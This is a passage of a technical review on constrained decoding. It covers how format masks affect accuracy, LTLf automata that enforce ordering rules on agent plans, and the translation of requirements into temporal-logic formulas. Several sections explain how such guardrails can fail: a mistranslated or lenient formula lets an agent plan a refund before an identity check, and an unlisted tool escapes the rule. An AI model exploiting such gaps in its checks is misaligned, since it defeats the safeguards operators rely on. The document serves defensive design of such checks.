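| GPT-5.4 nano | 70.8 | +2.5 | −15.9 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 78.6 | +1.2 | +1.6 (JSON only) |
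| Grok 4.1 Fast | 72.9 | +2.5 | +4.3 (JSON only) |

For most of the open-weight models, the request accounts for more than half of the loss. When the prompt contained both the grammar and examples, the request lowered these models' accuracy by 3.9 points on average, and the mask lowered it by another 1.6. Adding examples or a description of the schema to the prompt did not eliminate the loss.

Format constraints may reduce accuracy partly because models write less when they have to follow a format. In 71 percent of the comparisons, the formatted output was shorter than the free one, and correct answers turned into wrong ones most often where the length changed most. Some of these changes are due to chance, because Lee and colleagues sampled only one output per question at a high temperature.

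Format instructions are often long, and their length alone could reduce accuracy. Fan tested this with a prose prompt that asked for the same content as a large JSON schema, such as the known values and a check of each step, but didn't require any format. Claude Haiku 4.5 solved 88.7 percent of the hard mathematics problems with a short prompt, 80.7 percent with the prose prompt and 52.5 percent with the JSON prompt. For GPT-4o mini, the figures were 62.3, 53.7 and 34.3 percent. The JSON schema therefore reduced accuracy much more than long instructions alone did.

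For Haiku, however, the main cause was the length limit. With JSON, 49 percent of its replies reached the limit of 2,048 tokens. When Fan raised the limit to 8,192 tokens, accuracy rose to 84.0 percent, 4.7 points below free text. GPT-4o mini never reached the limit, and raising it barely improved the model's accuracy, which depended on the schema. The model solved 58 percent of the problems with a single reasoning field, about as many as in free text, but only 36 percent with the full schema. The full schema has more fields, deeper nesting and a longer description, so the experiment does not show which of these causes the loss.

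### Correct answers that software cannot read

An experiment's result can depend on how it scores malformed outputs. Lee and colleagues first extracted the answers to the mathematics problems with a program, which rejected "10%" where the solution was 10 and "864" where the solution also gave the unit. Such failures were more common in formatted outputs than in free text. When they used a language model to compare the answers instead, the average loss in accuracy on these problems shrank from 10.1 to 6.6 points.

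In *The Constraint Tax*, Ray (2026) compared JSON requested in the prompt with JSON enforced by a mask, using three models with 0.5 to 1.7 billion parameters. On two-step arithmetic, 32.2 percent of the answers were right without the mask and 5.3 percent with it. But most of the right answers without the mask were in malformed JSON, so only 3.3 percent of those outputs were both right and usable. A program that needs valid JSON would therefore have received slightly more right answers with the mask, but also many more wrong answers that looked valid. Across all five types of task, the share of such wrong outputs was 49.5 percent without the mask and 88.9 percent with it.

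The scoring method can also favour the mask. *Constrained Decoding* (Nguyen, Silva and colleagues, 2026) reports that Gemma 2 9B's accuracy on school mathematics problems answered in JSON rose from 0 to 86.7 percent with a mask. Without it, the scoring software could parse only 0.2 percent of the model's outputs. JSON inside a Markdown code block counted as a failure, although many applications accept it. The gain therefore measures how often the model followed the exact format and is little evidence of its mathematical ability.

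### The mask itself

As the previous section explained, a mask never makes a valid output less probable. Nguyen and colleagues use this to prove that the model is at least as likely to give the correct answer with the mask as without it, if the reasoning stays the same and the mask allows that answer. The same is true of the reasoning and the answer together. So if only correctly formatted answers count, a mask that allows all of them cannot lower expected accuracy under the same prompt.

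The mask can lower measured accuracy if the scoring also accepts correct answers in the wrong format. Suppose 30 percent of a model's outputs are right and well formed, 40 percent are right but malformed, and the rest are wrong. With the mask, at least 30 percent will be right, but not necessarily the 70 percent that were right without it. This helps explain why Lee and colleagues, who accepted malformed answers, found a small loss from the mask, while Nguyen and colleagues, who rejected them, found gains.

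Nguyen and colleagues also distinguished masks that enforce only the format from masks that add knowledge about the answer, for example that joining the last letters of four words must give exactly four letters. The table shows percentage accuracy on this task when the models reasoned freely and then wrote the answer in JSON.

| Model | No mask | Format only | Format and four letters |
|---|---|---|---|
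| Llama 3 8B | 53.6 | 53.6 | 71.0 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 42.5 | 42.6 | 56.6 |
| Qwen3 8B | 72.0 | 72.0 | 76.4 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 87.6 | 87.6 | 92.8 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 93.9 | 94.7 | 95.7 |

These models already followed the format most of the time, so enforcing it changed almost nothing. The gain came from the four-letter rule. In one case, the model had worked out the letters o, y, a and a in its reasoning but answered "oya". With the rule, it answered "oyaa".

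A mask can also reduce accuracy if it conflicts with the prompt. Nguyen and colleagues asked four Qwen models to label film reviews "Positive" or "Negative", but the mask allowed only other words, such as "Good" or "Bad". Accuracy fell by 6 to 9 points, but it did not fall when the mask allowed the requested labels.

One of Ray's experiments seems to contradict the proof. Qwen2.5 1.5B had to turn 200 meeting requests into calendar records. All the records fitted the schema, both with only a prompt and with a mask for that schema, but the share that were right fell from 91.5 percent with only the prompt to 48.0 percent with the mask. In 102 of the 104 records that were wrong with the mask, the only error was the duration. For one 30-minute meeting, the model wrote 180 minutes.

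The task is mostly copying, so a lack of reasoning probably didn't cause the drop in accuracy. A mask that allowed every valid record could not have caused it either, because the correct records were already valid without the mask. Something else must have differed between the two conditions. The decoding engine may have enforced a narrower format than the schema, for example by fixing the spacing or the order of the fields, or the prompts may have differed. Ray also found that the accuracy of another model, SmolLM2, depended on the engine. The result is a good reason to test an engine before using it, though it is only weak evidence that masks in general make small models less accurate.

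### Reasoning first, formatting afterwards

The most reliable remedy is to let the model finish its reasoning before it has to follow a format. The simplest way is to use one call to get a free-text answer and a second to convert it to the required format. In Lee and colleagues' experiments with open-weight models, this significantly improved accuracy in 42 of 72 combinations of model, task and format, and reduced it in 2. Letting the model reason in a hidden scratchpad before writing the formatted answer improved 43 combinations but made 11 worse. The scratchpad did not help with writing tasks, where asking for LaTeX lowered the quality of the prose. Using two calls recovered part of that loss.

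A single prompt can also ask for free reasoning first and JSON afterwards. On Fan's hard mathematics problems, this raised Haiku's accuracy from 54 to 82 percent and GPT-4o mini's from 37 to 57 percent. In free text, the models scored 89 and 60 percent respectively. Some of Haiku's gain probably comes from avoiding the length limit.

In Nguyen and colleagues' version, the software switches the mask on when the model would otherwise end its free text. This adds fewer than 15 tokens, whereas a second call nearly doubles the token count. They also compared this method with having the model reason inside a JSON field, using a mask in both cases. On the last-letter task, Llama 3 8B scored 71.0 percent with free reasoning and 2.0 percent with reasoning in JSON. The gap was much smaller for Qwen3.5 27B, which scored 95.7 and 93.3 percent.

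All these methods guarantee the format of only the final answer, and only if the mask is on while the model writes it. The final answer may also differ from the one the reasoning reached. Tam and colleagues found that the conversion step occasionally introduced errors, which slightly lowered Llama 3 8B's scores.

### Which models lose accuracy

The evidence that requesting a format lowers accuracy is strongest for open-weight models with 3 to 32 billion parameters. The loss persists when malformed answers count and when the format has a field for reasoning. Results for smaller models vary. In Ray's main experiment, the mask lowered accuracy for both Qwen models but raised it for SmolLM2, because SmolLM2 followed the format poorly without the mask.

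For closed models, the results depend on the model and the format. GPT-5 nano lost accuracy in Lee and colleagues' tests, but GPT-5.4 nano, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Grok 4.1 Fast lost none from the format request alone. GPT-5.4 nano did well with a JSON mask, but with an XML mask its accuracy in mathematics fell by 59 points, and it often wrote placeholder text instead of an answer. Lee and colleagues suspect that GPT-5.4 nano's training covered only JSON. The older GPT-5 nano did not have this problem with the same XML prompt.

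Haiku's large loss of accuracy in Fan's experiment does not contradict these results. Lee and colleagues used simple schemas and allowed 8,192 tokens, and Haiku also lost no accuracy in Fan's tests when the schema had only one field for reasoning.

It is less clear whether stronger models are unaffected. Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved about 89 percent of the hard mathematics problems in both free text and JSON. But when Fan later repeated a test with the full schema, the model solved only 60 and 63 percent, compared with 93 percent before. Fan attributes this to changes in the provider's service, which nobody outside the company can check. Claude Opus 4.7 fell from 96.2 to 91.0 percent on 133 competition problems, a difference of seven problems that could be due to chance (p = 0.09). Fan used no token-level grammar mask in these tests, so they measure the effects of the format request and the interface,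 not of constrained decoding.

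## Temporal-logic rules applied during decoding

Every LTLf formula has an equivalent finite automaton, so the masking loop that enforces a regular expression can also enforce a rule about the order of events. The simplest case is a plan that an agent writes in full before acting. Each line names one action, the lines form a trace, and the mask removes tokens that would make the trace break the rule.

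### The automaton for the refund rule

A program can build the automaton by working out, after each event, what the rest of the trace still has to satisfy. The shop's rule is

(not refund W verify) and G(refund → F log)

At the start, the rest of the trace must satisfy the whole formula, and a greeting doesn't change that. An identity check permanently satisfies the left half, so only G(refund → F log) remains. A refund then adds the requirement F log, and the next log entry removes it. If a refund comes before any identity check, the requirement becomes "false", which no continuation can satisfy. No other requirements can arise, so the automaton has four states. The table shows which state each event leads to.

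| State | greet | verify | refund | log | May the plan end here? | Fewest events to a valid ending |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0: not verified | 0 | 1 | 3 | 0 | yes | 0 |
| 1: verified, nothing owed | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | yes | 0 |
| 2: refund awaiting its log entry | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 | no | 1 |
| 3: rule broken | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | no | impossible |

A plan may end if the remaining requirement holds without any further events. With no events left, "weak until" and "always" hold but F log doesn't, so the automaton accepts only in states 0 and 1. The trace verify, refund, log, refund passes through states 1, 2 and 1 and ends in state 2, so the automaton rejects it.

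The mask blocks a refund in state 0 and the end of the plan in state 2, so the automaton never enters state 3. If the model gives the end symbol a high probability right after a refund, the software removes the symbol and the model has to write another action. That action could be another greeting or even a second refund instead of the log entry.

Without a length limit, generation could continue forever. When there is a limit, the software also blocks any event that would leave too little room for a valid ending. Suppose a plan can have at most four events and begins with greet, verify, refund. Only one event is left, and a valid ending from state 2 takes one event, so the mask allows only log. If the plan begins with verify, greet, greet, the mask blocks a refund as the fourth event because there would be no room for its log entry.

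This ensures that the log entry appears by the end of the plan, but not that it appears soon after the refund. With a limit of 100 events, a refund at step 2 can stay unlogged until step 100. A shop that wants prompt entries needs a stricter formula, such as G(refund → X log).

### From events to tokens

The name of an action often takes several tokens. Suppose the agent can also refer a customer to a colleague, and the tokenizer splits `refund` into `ref` and `und`, and `refer` into `ref` and `er`. Before the identity check, the mask must allow `ref`, because `refer` is a legal action, and then block `und`. If there is no `refer` action, the mask must block `ref` itself, or the model would get stuck partway through a name it is not allowed to complete.

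The software therefore combines two automata. The first, like the merged automaton of Koo and colleagues, reads tokens and recognises complete actions. The second reads those actions and tracks the rule. A combined state is a pair, such as "has read `ref`, not verified". The software then deletes the dead combined states.

To enforce a length limit, the software must also count tokens. If a refund call takes at least 15 tokens and a log entry at least 20, the software has to block refund calls when fewer than 35 tokens are left, not counting the end symbol. Asadulaev's rule for token limits does this unchanged. It has the same drawback as with JSON records, since the model may have room only for a log entry with an empty description.

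### How large the automaton can get

The standard translation first produces a nondeterministic automaton in which each state is a set of requirements still open. A formula with n parts can have up to 2ⁿ such sets. The translation then makes the automaton deterministic by tracking all the states the first automaton could be in, which can take about 2^(2ⁿ) states.

Some short formulas cause this doubly exponential growth. Suppose a plan contains exactly one refund, at the end, and its order number must match that of an order the agent looked up earlier. If n propositions encode the order number in binary, the formula can compare the two numbers one proposition at a time, so its length grows linearly with n. But a deterministic automaton needs a separate state for each possible set of orders looked up so far, because the refund could match any order in the set. With five propositions, there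 are 32 order numbers and about 4.3 billion possible sets.

Masking alone doesn't require the second stage. The software can track every state the nondeterministic automaton could be in and allow a token if it leads to at least one state from which acceptance is still possible. Methods that calculate the probability of a valid ending usually need a deterministic automaton.

Many practical rules need only small automata because they depend on little of the past. Ten independent rules of the form "every X needs a later Y" require at most 2¹⁰ = 1,024 states, because the automaton only has to track which of the ten are currently unfulfilled. But each further rule of this kind can double the number of states, so a long list of simple rules can still make the automaton impractically large.

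### TRIDENT

TRIDENT, an algorithm from 2025 that also circulated under the name ABS, combines a deterministic automaton with beam search. Two existing programs, LTLf2DFA and MONA, translate the formula. Each partial text in the beam has its own automaton state, and at each step the algorithm does the following:

1. It blocks every token that leads to a state too far from acceptance for the remaining steps.
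2. It ranks the other continuations by a score that combines the model's probabilities with information from the automaton about reaching acceptance.
3. It keeps the k best continuations. If there are fewer than k, it fills the beam with copies.

The TRIDENT paper proves by induction that the method's output always complies. Let T be the total number of decoding steps. If acceptance is at most T steps away at the start, then after t steps it is at most T − t steps away for every text in the beam, because step 1 of the method removes all other continuations. After T steps the distance is zero, so each text is valid. The proof doesn't depend on the model or the ranking.

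The output need not be the most probable valid text. For a Markov chain with one prescribed symbol at one position, the Viterbi algorithm finds that text in polynomial time by keeping only the best path to each state at each position. The developers are therefore wrong to argue that the problem is NP-hard even in this case. The algorithm doesn't help with language models, because they are not Markov chains.

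The first test used an image classifier instead of a language model. The classifier labelled sequences of clothing pictures, and thirteen rules described which items could form an outfit and in what order. For example, trousers cannot come after sandals, a dress cannot come after a T-shirt, and every outfit needs trousers or a dress. A sequence with sandals and a T-shirt has not yet broken any rule, but it can no longer include trousers or a dress, so the automaton is in a dead state. The rules depend only on which of the ten kinds of clothing have already appeared, so 1,024 states plus a rejecting one are enough.

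With TRIDENT, the share of sequences labelled entirely correctly rose from 64.1 to 80.7 percent. Every test sequence obeyed the rules, so the rules gave the classifier correct information about the answers. A rule that some real sequences break would force errors on those sequences.

The text test was CommonGen, which asks for a sentence containing given words, such as "dog", "frisbee", "catch" and "throw". With GPT-2, both TRIDENT and Ctrl-G, the method that uses a hidden Markov model, always included all the words. TRIDENT scored 47.9 on BLEU-4, a measure of overlap with reference sentences, compared with 32.1 for Ctrl-G. Ctrl-G was slightly ahead on two of the other three measures. TRIDENT took about a fifth of Ctrl-G's time with a beam of 4 texts and about four fifths with a beam of 128.

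In a second version of the task, the words had to appear in a given order. Llama 8B with TRIDENT complied every time. With only the prompt to guide them, GPT-4o complied in 73.9 percent of cases and o1, a reasoning model from 2024, in 99.8 percent. For this kind of rule, then, the mask matters mainly for weaker models or where one failure in 500 is too many. Llama with TRIDENT had the highest BLEU-4 score in this comparison but the lowest ROUGE-L score, another measure of overlap.

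### Plans for robots

Robot plans were an early application because a plan that ignores the state of the world fails when the robot tries to carry it out. *Grounded Decoding* (2023) selected tokens that were probable under both a language model and "grounded models", which estimate, for instance, what the robot can do and what is safe. This made infeasible steps less likely but didn't exclude them. The planner SELP (2024) translated instructions into LTL and used the resulting automaton to block steps that would violate the instructions. *Neurosymbolic Embodied Agents* (2026) used the preconditions of actions to constrain both decoding and a tree search over plans.

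*Meta-Ctrl* (Yidou-Weng, Sun and colleagues, 2026) addresses the size of the combined automaton. Its syntactic automaton reads tokens and enforces the notation. Its semantic automaton reads complete actions with their objects, such as `OPEN(dishwasher)`, and tracks what the robot is holding, which containers are open and which goals it has reached. The semantic automaton is built directly from a task description, without an LTLf formula. In one example, Llama 3 8B planned to put a mug into a closed dishwasher. The semantic automaton blocks this action until the plan has opened the door.

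Merging the two automata for a typical household task would produce 350 million states, and calculating the probabilities of valid endings would take 107 terabytes of memory. Kept separate, they have 57,000 states and need 1.6 gigabytes. The separation works because the semantic automaton moves only when an action is complete. If A is the set of possible next actions, the probability that the plan will turn out valid is

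P(valid | text) = Σ_{a∈A} P(a | text) · P(syntax holds | text, a) · P(rules hold | earlier actions, a)

The last factor depends only on the actions, not on how they are split into tokens. This is exact only if each sequence of actions has a single tokenization, so the syntactic automaton requires the tokenizer's standard one. The probabilities are still approximations because they come from hidden Markov models, as in Ctrl-G.

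On 100 household tasks from the WAH-NL benchmark, Llama 3.1 8B alone solved none and wrote only one plan that the simulator could execute. Enforcing only the syntax didn't change either number. Adding the semantic automaton made all 100 plans executable, and 47 solved the task. That automaton contains the exact goal, which the benchmark supplies, so these results don't measure the model's planning ability alone.

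A second benchmark, with 342 tasks in the simulator VirtualHome and 100 in BEHAVIOR, helps to separate the contributions. Each task requires a sequence of actions. The table shows the percentage of plans that achieved the goal and the percentage that ran to the end. All results except those for the search are from Llama 3 8B.

| Method | VirtualHome: goal | VirtualHome: ran | BEHAVIOR: goal | BEHAVIOR: ran |
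|---|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 21.3 | 23.6 | 10 | 16 |
| Mask for syntax only | 1.4 | 97.3 | 12 | 20 |
| Search through the automaton, no language model | 83.8 | 93.1 | 31 | 77 |
| Mask from both automata | 81.7 | 87.5 | 33 | 85 |
| Both automata, uniform surrogate | 90.7 | 97.7 | 36 | 89 |
| Both automata, trained surrogate | 90.4 | 97.7 | 34 | 89 |

With only the syntax mask, the model tended to write the shortest well-formed plan, which ran without errors but achieved nothing. In a related test, the model was asked for intermediate goals for turning on a light. It wrote only that the character is next to the light, which was already true.

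Most of the improvement on VirtualHome comes from the automaton. A plain search of the automaton without a language model achieved the goal in 83.8 percent of tasks, and masking the language model's output did no better. The model helped only when the decoder also weighted each step by the estimated probability of a valid ending.

### Required but rare actions

The uniform surrogate treats all next actions as equally likely, while the trained one approximates the language model's behaviour. The uniform surrogate achieved slightly more goals on three of the benchmark's four test sets, although a closer approximation should give better plans. Yidou-Weng and colleagues attribute this result to actions that a task requires but the model almost never writes. The actions for sleeping and for plugging in a device, for example, never occurred in about 100 million sampled tokens. A faithful surrogate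 therefore gives them almost no probability, which penalises steps that the constraint is supposed to enforce. Sampling more varied training plans did not supply the missing actions.

The measured effect on VirtualHome is only 0.3 points, while the benchmark's scoring software can give identical plans scores that differ by up to 1.4 points. But the problem would remain even with a perfect surrogate, because it comes from the target distribution.

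Suppose a model pays a refund in half of its plans, always after an identity check, but logs only a tenth of those refunds. The valid plans, which either pay no refund or log the one they pay, have a total probability of 0.5 + 0.05 = 0.55, so refunds appear in only 9 percent of them. A decoder that matched the conditional distribution exactly would rarely pay refunds. Masking would keep the share at one half and make the model add the missing log entries. The shop would prefer the masked distribution here, even though its difference from the conditional one is usually a bias to correct, because a customer's refund shouldn't depend on how often the model omits the log entry.

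### Costs and limits of Meta-Ctrl

Meta-Ctrl takes about three seconds per task to build its automata, and then about as long per token as unconstrained decoding (20.6 and 20.9 milliseconds). Yidou-Weng and colleagues moved the system to two other models without any training, and goal achievement on VirtualHome rose from 50.8 to 90.7 percent with Qwen3-8B and from 47.5 to 89.4 percent with Gemma-3-12B.

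Claude Opus 4.8 achieved 87.9 percent of the same goals without an automaton. On BEHAVIOR, Claude Sonnet 4.6 achieved 84 percent, compared with 34 percent for Llama with Meta-Ctrl. BEHAVIOR's prompts don't list the properties of objects, such as whether a container can be opened. A program can read 82 percent of the necessary preconditions from VirtualHome's prompts but only 24 percent from BEHAVIOR's. The researchers took the missing information from BEHAVIOR's public catalogue of objects and added a few general rules, such as that buckets have no lids.

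These rules reject 17 of BEHAVIOR's 100 reference plans, including some that open buckets. When the automaton finds no valid plan, the decoder enforces only the syntax, so the semantic guarantee covers only tasks for which the automaton finds one. An incorrect rule can therefore remove the guarantee from a task that the robot could have carried out.

On a real robot, the guarantee also depends on the vision software, because the automaton starts from the state of the table as that software perceives it. A plan can be valid for that state but wrong for the actual one. In 60 trials on three tasks, all the plans written with Meta-Ctrl were valid and 51 succeeded. The other nine failed because of errors in perception or in handling the objects. Without Meta-Ctrl, Llama wrote 3 valid plans in 60 trials.

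### Which propositions a mask can enforce

A temporal rule constrains the output only if software can tell from the generated tokens which propositions are true. Action names in a fixed notation are the easiest case. If the only way to request a refund is to write `refund(`, the automaton detects every request. But whoever defines the proposition has to include every relevant action. If the shop later adds a `credit_account` tool that also pays out money, and nobody adds it to the definition of "refund", the mask will let the agent use it before any identity check.

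Keywords in ordinary text are less reliable. In the ordered version of CommonGen, the label for each step is one of the required words, the full stop, the end symbol or "no match". A program can assign these labels by comparing strings, so the rule about their order is exact, but the list of accepted forms determines whether "caught" counts as "catch". An agent can also promise a refund without using the word "refund", by writing "you will get your money back".

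"The text is polite" has no such list. A classifier can label a finished sentence, but a mask needs a decision at every token, and an unfinished sentence such as "I would be glad to help if you" can still end politely or rudely. The software could generate several complete sentences and discard those that the classifier rejects. The automaton would then guarantee only that the classifier labelled each remaining sentence polite. If the classifier misses 5 percent of rude sentences, the rule G polite lets those through even when the software enforces it exactly.

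Other propositions depend on events outside the text, such as whether an identity check succeeded. In a plan written in advance, the mask therefore guarantees only that the check comes before the refund. Systems such as Agent-C and MENTOR mask tool calls while the agent is running, when the results of earlier calls are available.

Rules can also apply to choices in the agent's own program. *Learning Context-Free Grammars for Grammar-Constrained Decoding via Declarative Agentic Programming with Guarantees* (2026) describes an agent that chooses among options its program offers, under LTL rules such as never using the test data during training. The program receives the model's choice directly, so it doesn't have to infer the propositions from free text. If a choice would break a rule, the program rejects it and prompts the model again. This doesn't require token probabilities, so it also works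 with models available only through a provider's interface. But a model can keep choosing forbidden options, so the program needs a limit on attempts and a permitted default action.

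## Translating requirements into formal rules

A mask or monitor enforces the formula it receives, so if the formula is wrong, the software can work perfectly and still allow the behaviour the shop wanted to prevent. Dantas and colleagues call this false assurance and give the example of a model checker that finds no violation in an unsafe plan.

### By hand and from templates

An engineer who knows temporal logic can write the formula directly, and others can pick a template and fill in the events. A catalogue that Matthew Dwyer and colleagues published in 1998 lists templates for requirements that recur in practice, and two of them fit the shop's rule. "P needs an earlier S" becomes ¬P W S, and "every P needs a later S" becomes G(P → F S).

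Whoever translates a requirement into a formal rule has to settle questions that the original sentence leaves open. *LTLGuard* (Andresel, Mateis and colleagues, 2026) gives the example "every request is followed by a grant". The grant could come in the same step, written G(request → grant), in the next step, written G(request → X grant), or at any later step, written G(request → X F grant).

### Translation with placeholders

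A language model can propose a formula for a sentence in ordinary language. Many systems split this work into steps. For the sentence "Never pay a refund before the identity check has succeeded", they are:

1. Find the phrases that describe events and replace them with placeholders, which gives "Never p1 before p2".
2. Translate this sentence into (not p1) W p2.
3. Put the events back, which gives (not refund) W verify.
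4. Check that the formula is well formed and has the right meaning.

Replacing the events in a requirement with placeholders makes sentences from different fields look alike. "Never open the valve before the pump has stopped" becomes "Never p1 before p2", as do sentences of the same form from other fields, so a model needs fewer examples from each field. In *NL2TL*, Chen, Gandhi and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned models on such sentences and published 28,000 pairs of sentences and formulas.

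*Grammar-Forced Translation of Natural Language to Temporal Logic using LLMs* (English, Simon and colleagues, 2025) presents GraFT, a system that restricts the model's choices in the first two steps. For step 1, a small model labels each token 0 if it belongs to no event, or 1 to 5 for the event it refers to. In "Redirect the asset near 24th avenue. Follow if it leaves there", the words "asset" and "it" get the same number. A GPT model that rewrites the whole sentence can damage it, and in one example the model dropped the word "eventually". For step 2, a second model writes the formula under a grammar mask, which keeps every formula well formed by allowing only 1 to 20 of the model's 32,182 tokens at each position. English and colleagues also apply the mask during training.

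The table shows GraFT's accuracy in percent on three datasets of commands, mostly for robots.

| Dataset | Sentences | Distinct formulas | 500 training examples | 2,000 training examples | Trained only on the other two datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CW | 2,130 | 39 | 97.7 | 99.9 | 63.2 |
| GLTL | 11,153 | 188 | 91.5 | 99.8 | 41.1 |
| Navigation | 7,079 | 142 | 85.0 | 99.1 | 21.2 |

The high scores are less impressive than they look, because thousands of sentences share a few dozen or a few hundred formulas, and a model can do well by recognising formulas from its training. The last column, where the dataset is unfamiliar, is closer to what a shop with its own rules would face. But in that experiment GraFT scored only 48 to 73 percent even on the datasets it had trained on, so the unfamiliar dataset explains only part of the drop.

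Andresel and colleagues used 70 requirements to measure how often language models wrote well-formed formulas and how often those formulas were correct. Mistral 7B on its own wrote a well-formed formula for 10.0 percent of the requirements and a correct one for 7.1 percent. With their toolchain, which includes a grammar mask, it wrote a well-formed formula for 92.8 percent but a correct one for only about 40 percent, so more than half of the well-formed formulas were wrong. Describing the grammar in the prompt without enforcing it worsened the results of all four models tested. The share of well-formed formulas from the best model, Qwen2.5 14B, fell from 95.7 to 57.1 percent.

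### Letting the user correct parts of a formula

*nl2spec* (Cosler, Hahn and colleagues, 2023) describes a tool that uses a language model to translate a sentence into a formula and shows which part of the formula came from which part of the sentence. In one example, it links "do not hold at the same time" to !(g0 & g1), meaning "not both g0 and g1". The user can add, change or delete these links. The tool then puts the corrected links into the prompt, and the model translates the sentence again.

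Cosler and colleagues tested translation into temporal logic on 36 sentences that five experts had written and expected to be difficult. Codex, an OpenAI model from 2022, translated 16 of them as the experts intended (44.4 percent), and a template-based tool translated one. After at most three rounds of edits per sentence, Codex's total rose to 31 (86.1 percent). The researchers could compare the results with the experts' formulas, so the second figure shows what is possible for someone who can recognise the right formula. Someone who can't read temporal logic might do worse.

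At least nine of the sentences were ambiguous, including "Whenever a holds, b must hold in the next two steps." The expert meant that b holds now or in the next step, but the tool translated it as b holding exactly two steps later. The sentence could also be read as requiring b in both of the next two steps. Which reading is right depends on what the writer wanted, so skill in logic can't settle it.

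### A well-formed mistranslation

Suppose the shop writes its identity rule as "A refund requires an identity check" and the model translates it as

(F refund) → (F verify)

This formula means that a conversation with a refund must also contain an identity check, but it allows the refund to come first. It parses, and it looks reasonable because the sentence being translated doesn't specify the order of the two events.

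| Trace | Intended rule | Mistranslation |
|---|---|---|
| greet, verify, refund, log | allowed | allowed |
| greet, refund, log | forbidden | forbidden |
| refund, verify, log | forbidden | allowed |

A mask for this formula would let the agent plan a refund to a stranger, and would then prevent the plan from ending until it included an identity check, so every plan would satisfy the formula.

Errors can also make a rule too strict. Cosler and colleagues' tool translated "whenever a holds, b holds as well" as G(a & b), which requires both to hold all the time. The shop would notice such a mistake on the first day, because the agent couldn't do anything else. A too lenient rule doesn't block anything people expect to work, so it can stay in use until somebody exploits the gap.

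### Translations into a planning language

The best-known figures on wrong translations come from planning. The Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL) describes a planning task in two files. The domain file lists the possible actions, along with their preconditions and effects. The problem file lists the objects, the initial state and the goal. A conventional planner then searches for a sequence of actions that reaches the goal.

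*Planetarium* (Zuo, Piedrahita Velez and colleagues, 2024) tested whether language models can write the problem file from a description in English. Its benchmark has 145,918 pairs of descriptions and files about stacking blocks, carrying balls between rooms and painting floor tiles. Earlier studies often counted a file as correct if a planner could solve it, but a solvable file can describe a different task. For example, if the user wants a tower of three blocks and the file's goal is to stack only two, the planner will find a valid plan, but that plan may leave out the third block.

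Comparing the text of two files doesn't work either, because the same goal can be written in many ways. If there are only two blocks, the goal "b2 is on b1" implies that b1 is on the table, that nothing is on b2 and that the robot's hand is empty. Zuo and colleagues' program therefore adds all implied facts to both goals. It then turns each file into a graph of objects and facts, and checks whether renaming the objects can make the two graphs match. Zuo and colleagues prove that this test is correct for their definition of equivalence.

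Without fine-tuning, 96.1 percent of GPT-4o's files parsed and 94.4 percent were solvable, but only 24.8 percent were correct. The best fine-tuned model, Gemma 2 27B, got 34.2 percent correct. Dantas and colleagues report the two correctness figures as a range, but they are the results of two models from 2024, and other models scored lower.

Many of the errors also had little to do with misunderstanding the task. The models often declared types for objects although the domain file had none, probably because similar files in their training data did. When Zuo and colleagues ignored this mistake, accuracy rose considerably. Planetarium gave the models a correct domain file, so it didn't measure the risk of checking plans against wrong preconditions and effects. That risk is real, and Dantas and colleagues take the result as a warning about it.

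Newer benchmarks test more of the translation. *PDDLCoder* (2026) introduces a benchmark where the model must work out the preconditions and effects itself, and the resulting plan runs in a simulated environment. *From Solver Feedback to Faithful Plans* (2026) counts a success only if the file is solvable and preserves the original task's goal, objects and types. Exact equivalence remains hard to test outside a few domains. *Grounded Evaluation and Repair for NL-to-PDDL Problem Generation* (2026) uses Planetarium's test for three domains but compares only the structure of the files in three others, including logistics.

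### Checking the meaning

The simplest way to test a formula is to run it on example traces with known answers. The choice of examples matters, because the mistranslated identity rule passes the first two examples in the table above and fails only the third. People easily think of a normal refund and of a refund without any identity check, but they may overlook a check that comes too late.

Software can find the missing example if it has a second formula to compare with. Two formulas A and B are equivalent if no trace satisfies one and violates the other, so a solver searches for a trace that satisfies

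(A and not B) or (B and not A)

The trace "refund, verify" distinguishes the intended rule from the mistranslation. The shop can decide whether to allow it without reading either formula. According to Andresel and colleagues, the tool LLMon generates several readings of a requirement and uses traces of this kind to help users choose between them.

Benchmarks compare a translation with an expert's reference formula. *NeuroNL2LTL* (2026) uses the program Spot to test whether the two accept exactly the same traces. The result can depend on assumptions about the system. Applied to refunds, one of the experts' formulas in the nl2spec test would be (F refund) → (not refund U (verify and not refund)). This is equivalent to (not refund) W verify if each step has only one event. If a refund and an identity check can share a step, only the second formula allows a trace whose first step contains both.

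An equivalence test also needs both formulas to use the same names. If one has `refund` and the other `pay_back`, a solver treats them as unrelated events. For this reason, *Translating Natural Language to Strategic Temporal Specifications via LLMs* (2026), which covers a logic about what groups of agents can achieve, uses a language model to judge whether formulas are equivalent. This solves the naming problem, but the result lacks the certainty of a formal test.

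Some checks need no second formula. A solver can test whether any trace satisfies a set of rules. If none does, Andresel and colleagues' toolchain identifies a group of rules that contradict each other. *End-to-End Abstraction-Based Control with LLM-Enhanced NL-to-LTL Translation* (2026) also discards trivial formulas when it generates test data. The mistranslated identity rule would pass both tests, because some traces satisfy it and others don't.

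A vacuity check detects rules that hold whether or not the agent does what they require. Suppose the logging rule G(refund → F log) refers to an event called `refund`, but the shop's software records `issue_refund`. The proposition `refund` is then false at every step, so the rule holds on every trace, even if the agent never logs anything. To detect this, the checker replaces F log with "false" and tests the rule again. If the rule still holds, the log entries did not affect the result. The cause may be harmless, such as a test in which no customer wanted a refund, so a person has to review it.

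Another check translates the formula back into English for the user. *End-to-End Abstraction-Based Control with LLM-Enhanced NL-to-LTL Translation* does this with fixed templates, such as "always … holds". The result is clumsy but follows the formula exactly. *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (2026) has the language model explain its own formula, and the explanation is easier to read. But a model that was given the original sentence may explain what the sentence meant instead of what the formula means. For the mistranslation above, it could write "the customer's identity must be checked before a refund", and the user would approve the wrong rule. Using a separate model that is given only the formula avoids this problem.

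Translating the sentence several times also helps. Cosler and colleagues' tool queries the model repeatedly, shows the most frequent answer and uses its share of the votes as a confidence score. Disagreement is a useful warning, and an equivalence test can find a concrete trace that one translation allows and another forbids, which can be shown to the user. Agreement is weaker evidence that a translation is right, because if the sentence leaves out the order of events, every translation may leave it out too.

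### From events to propositions

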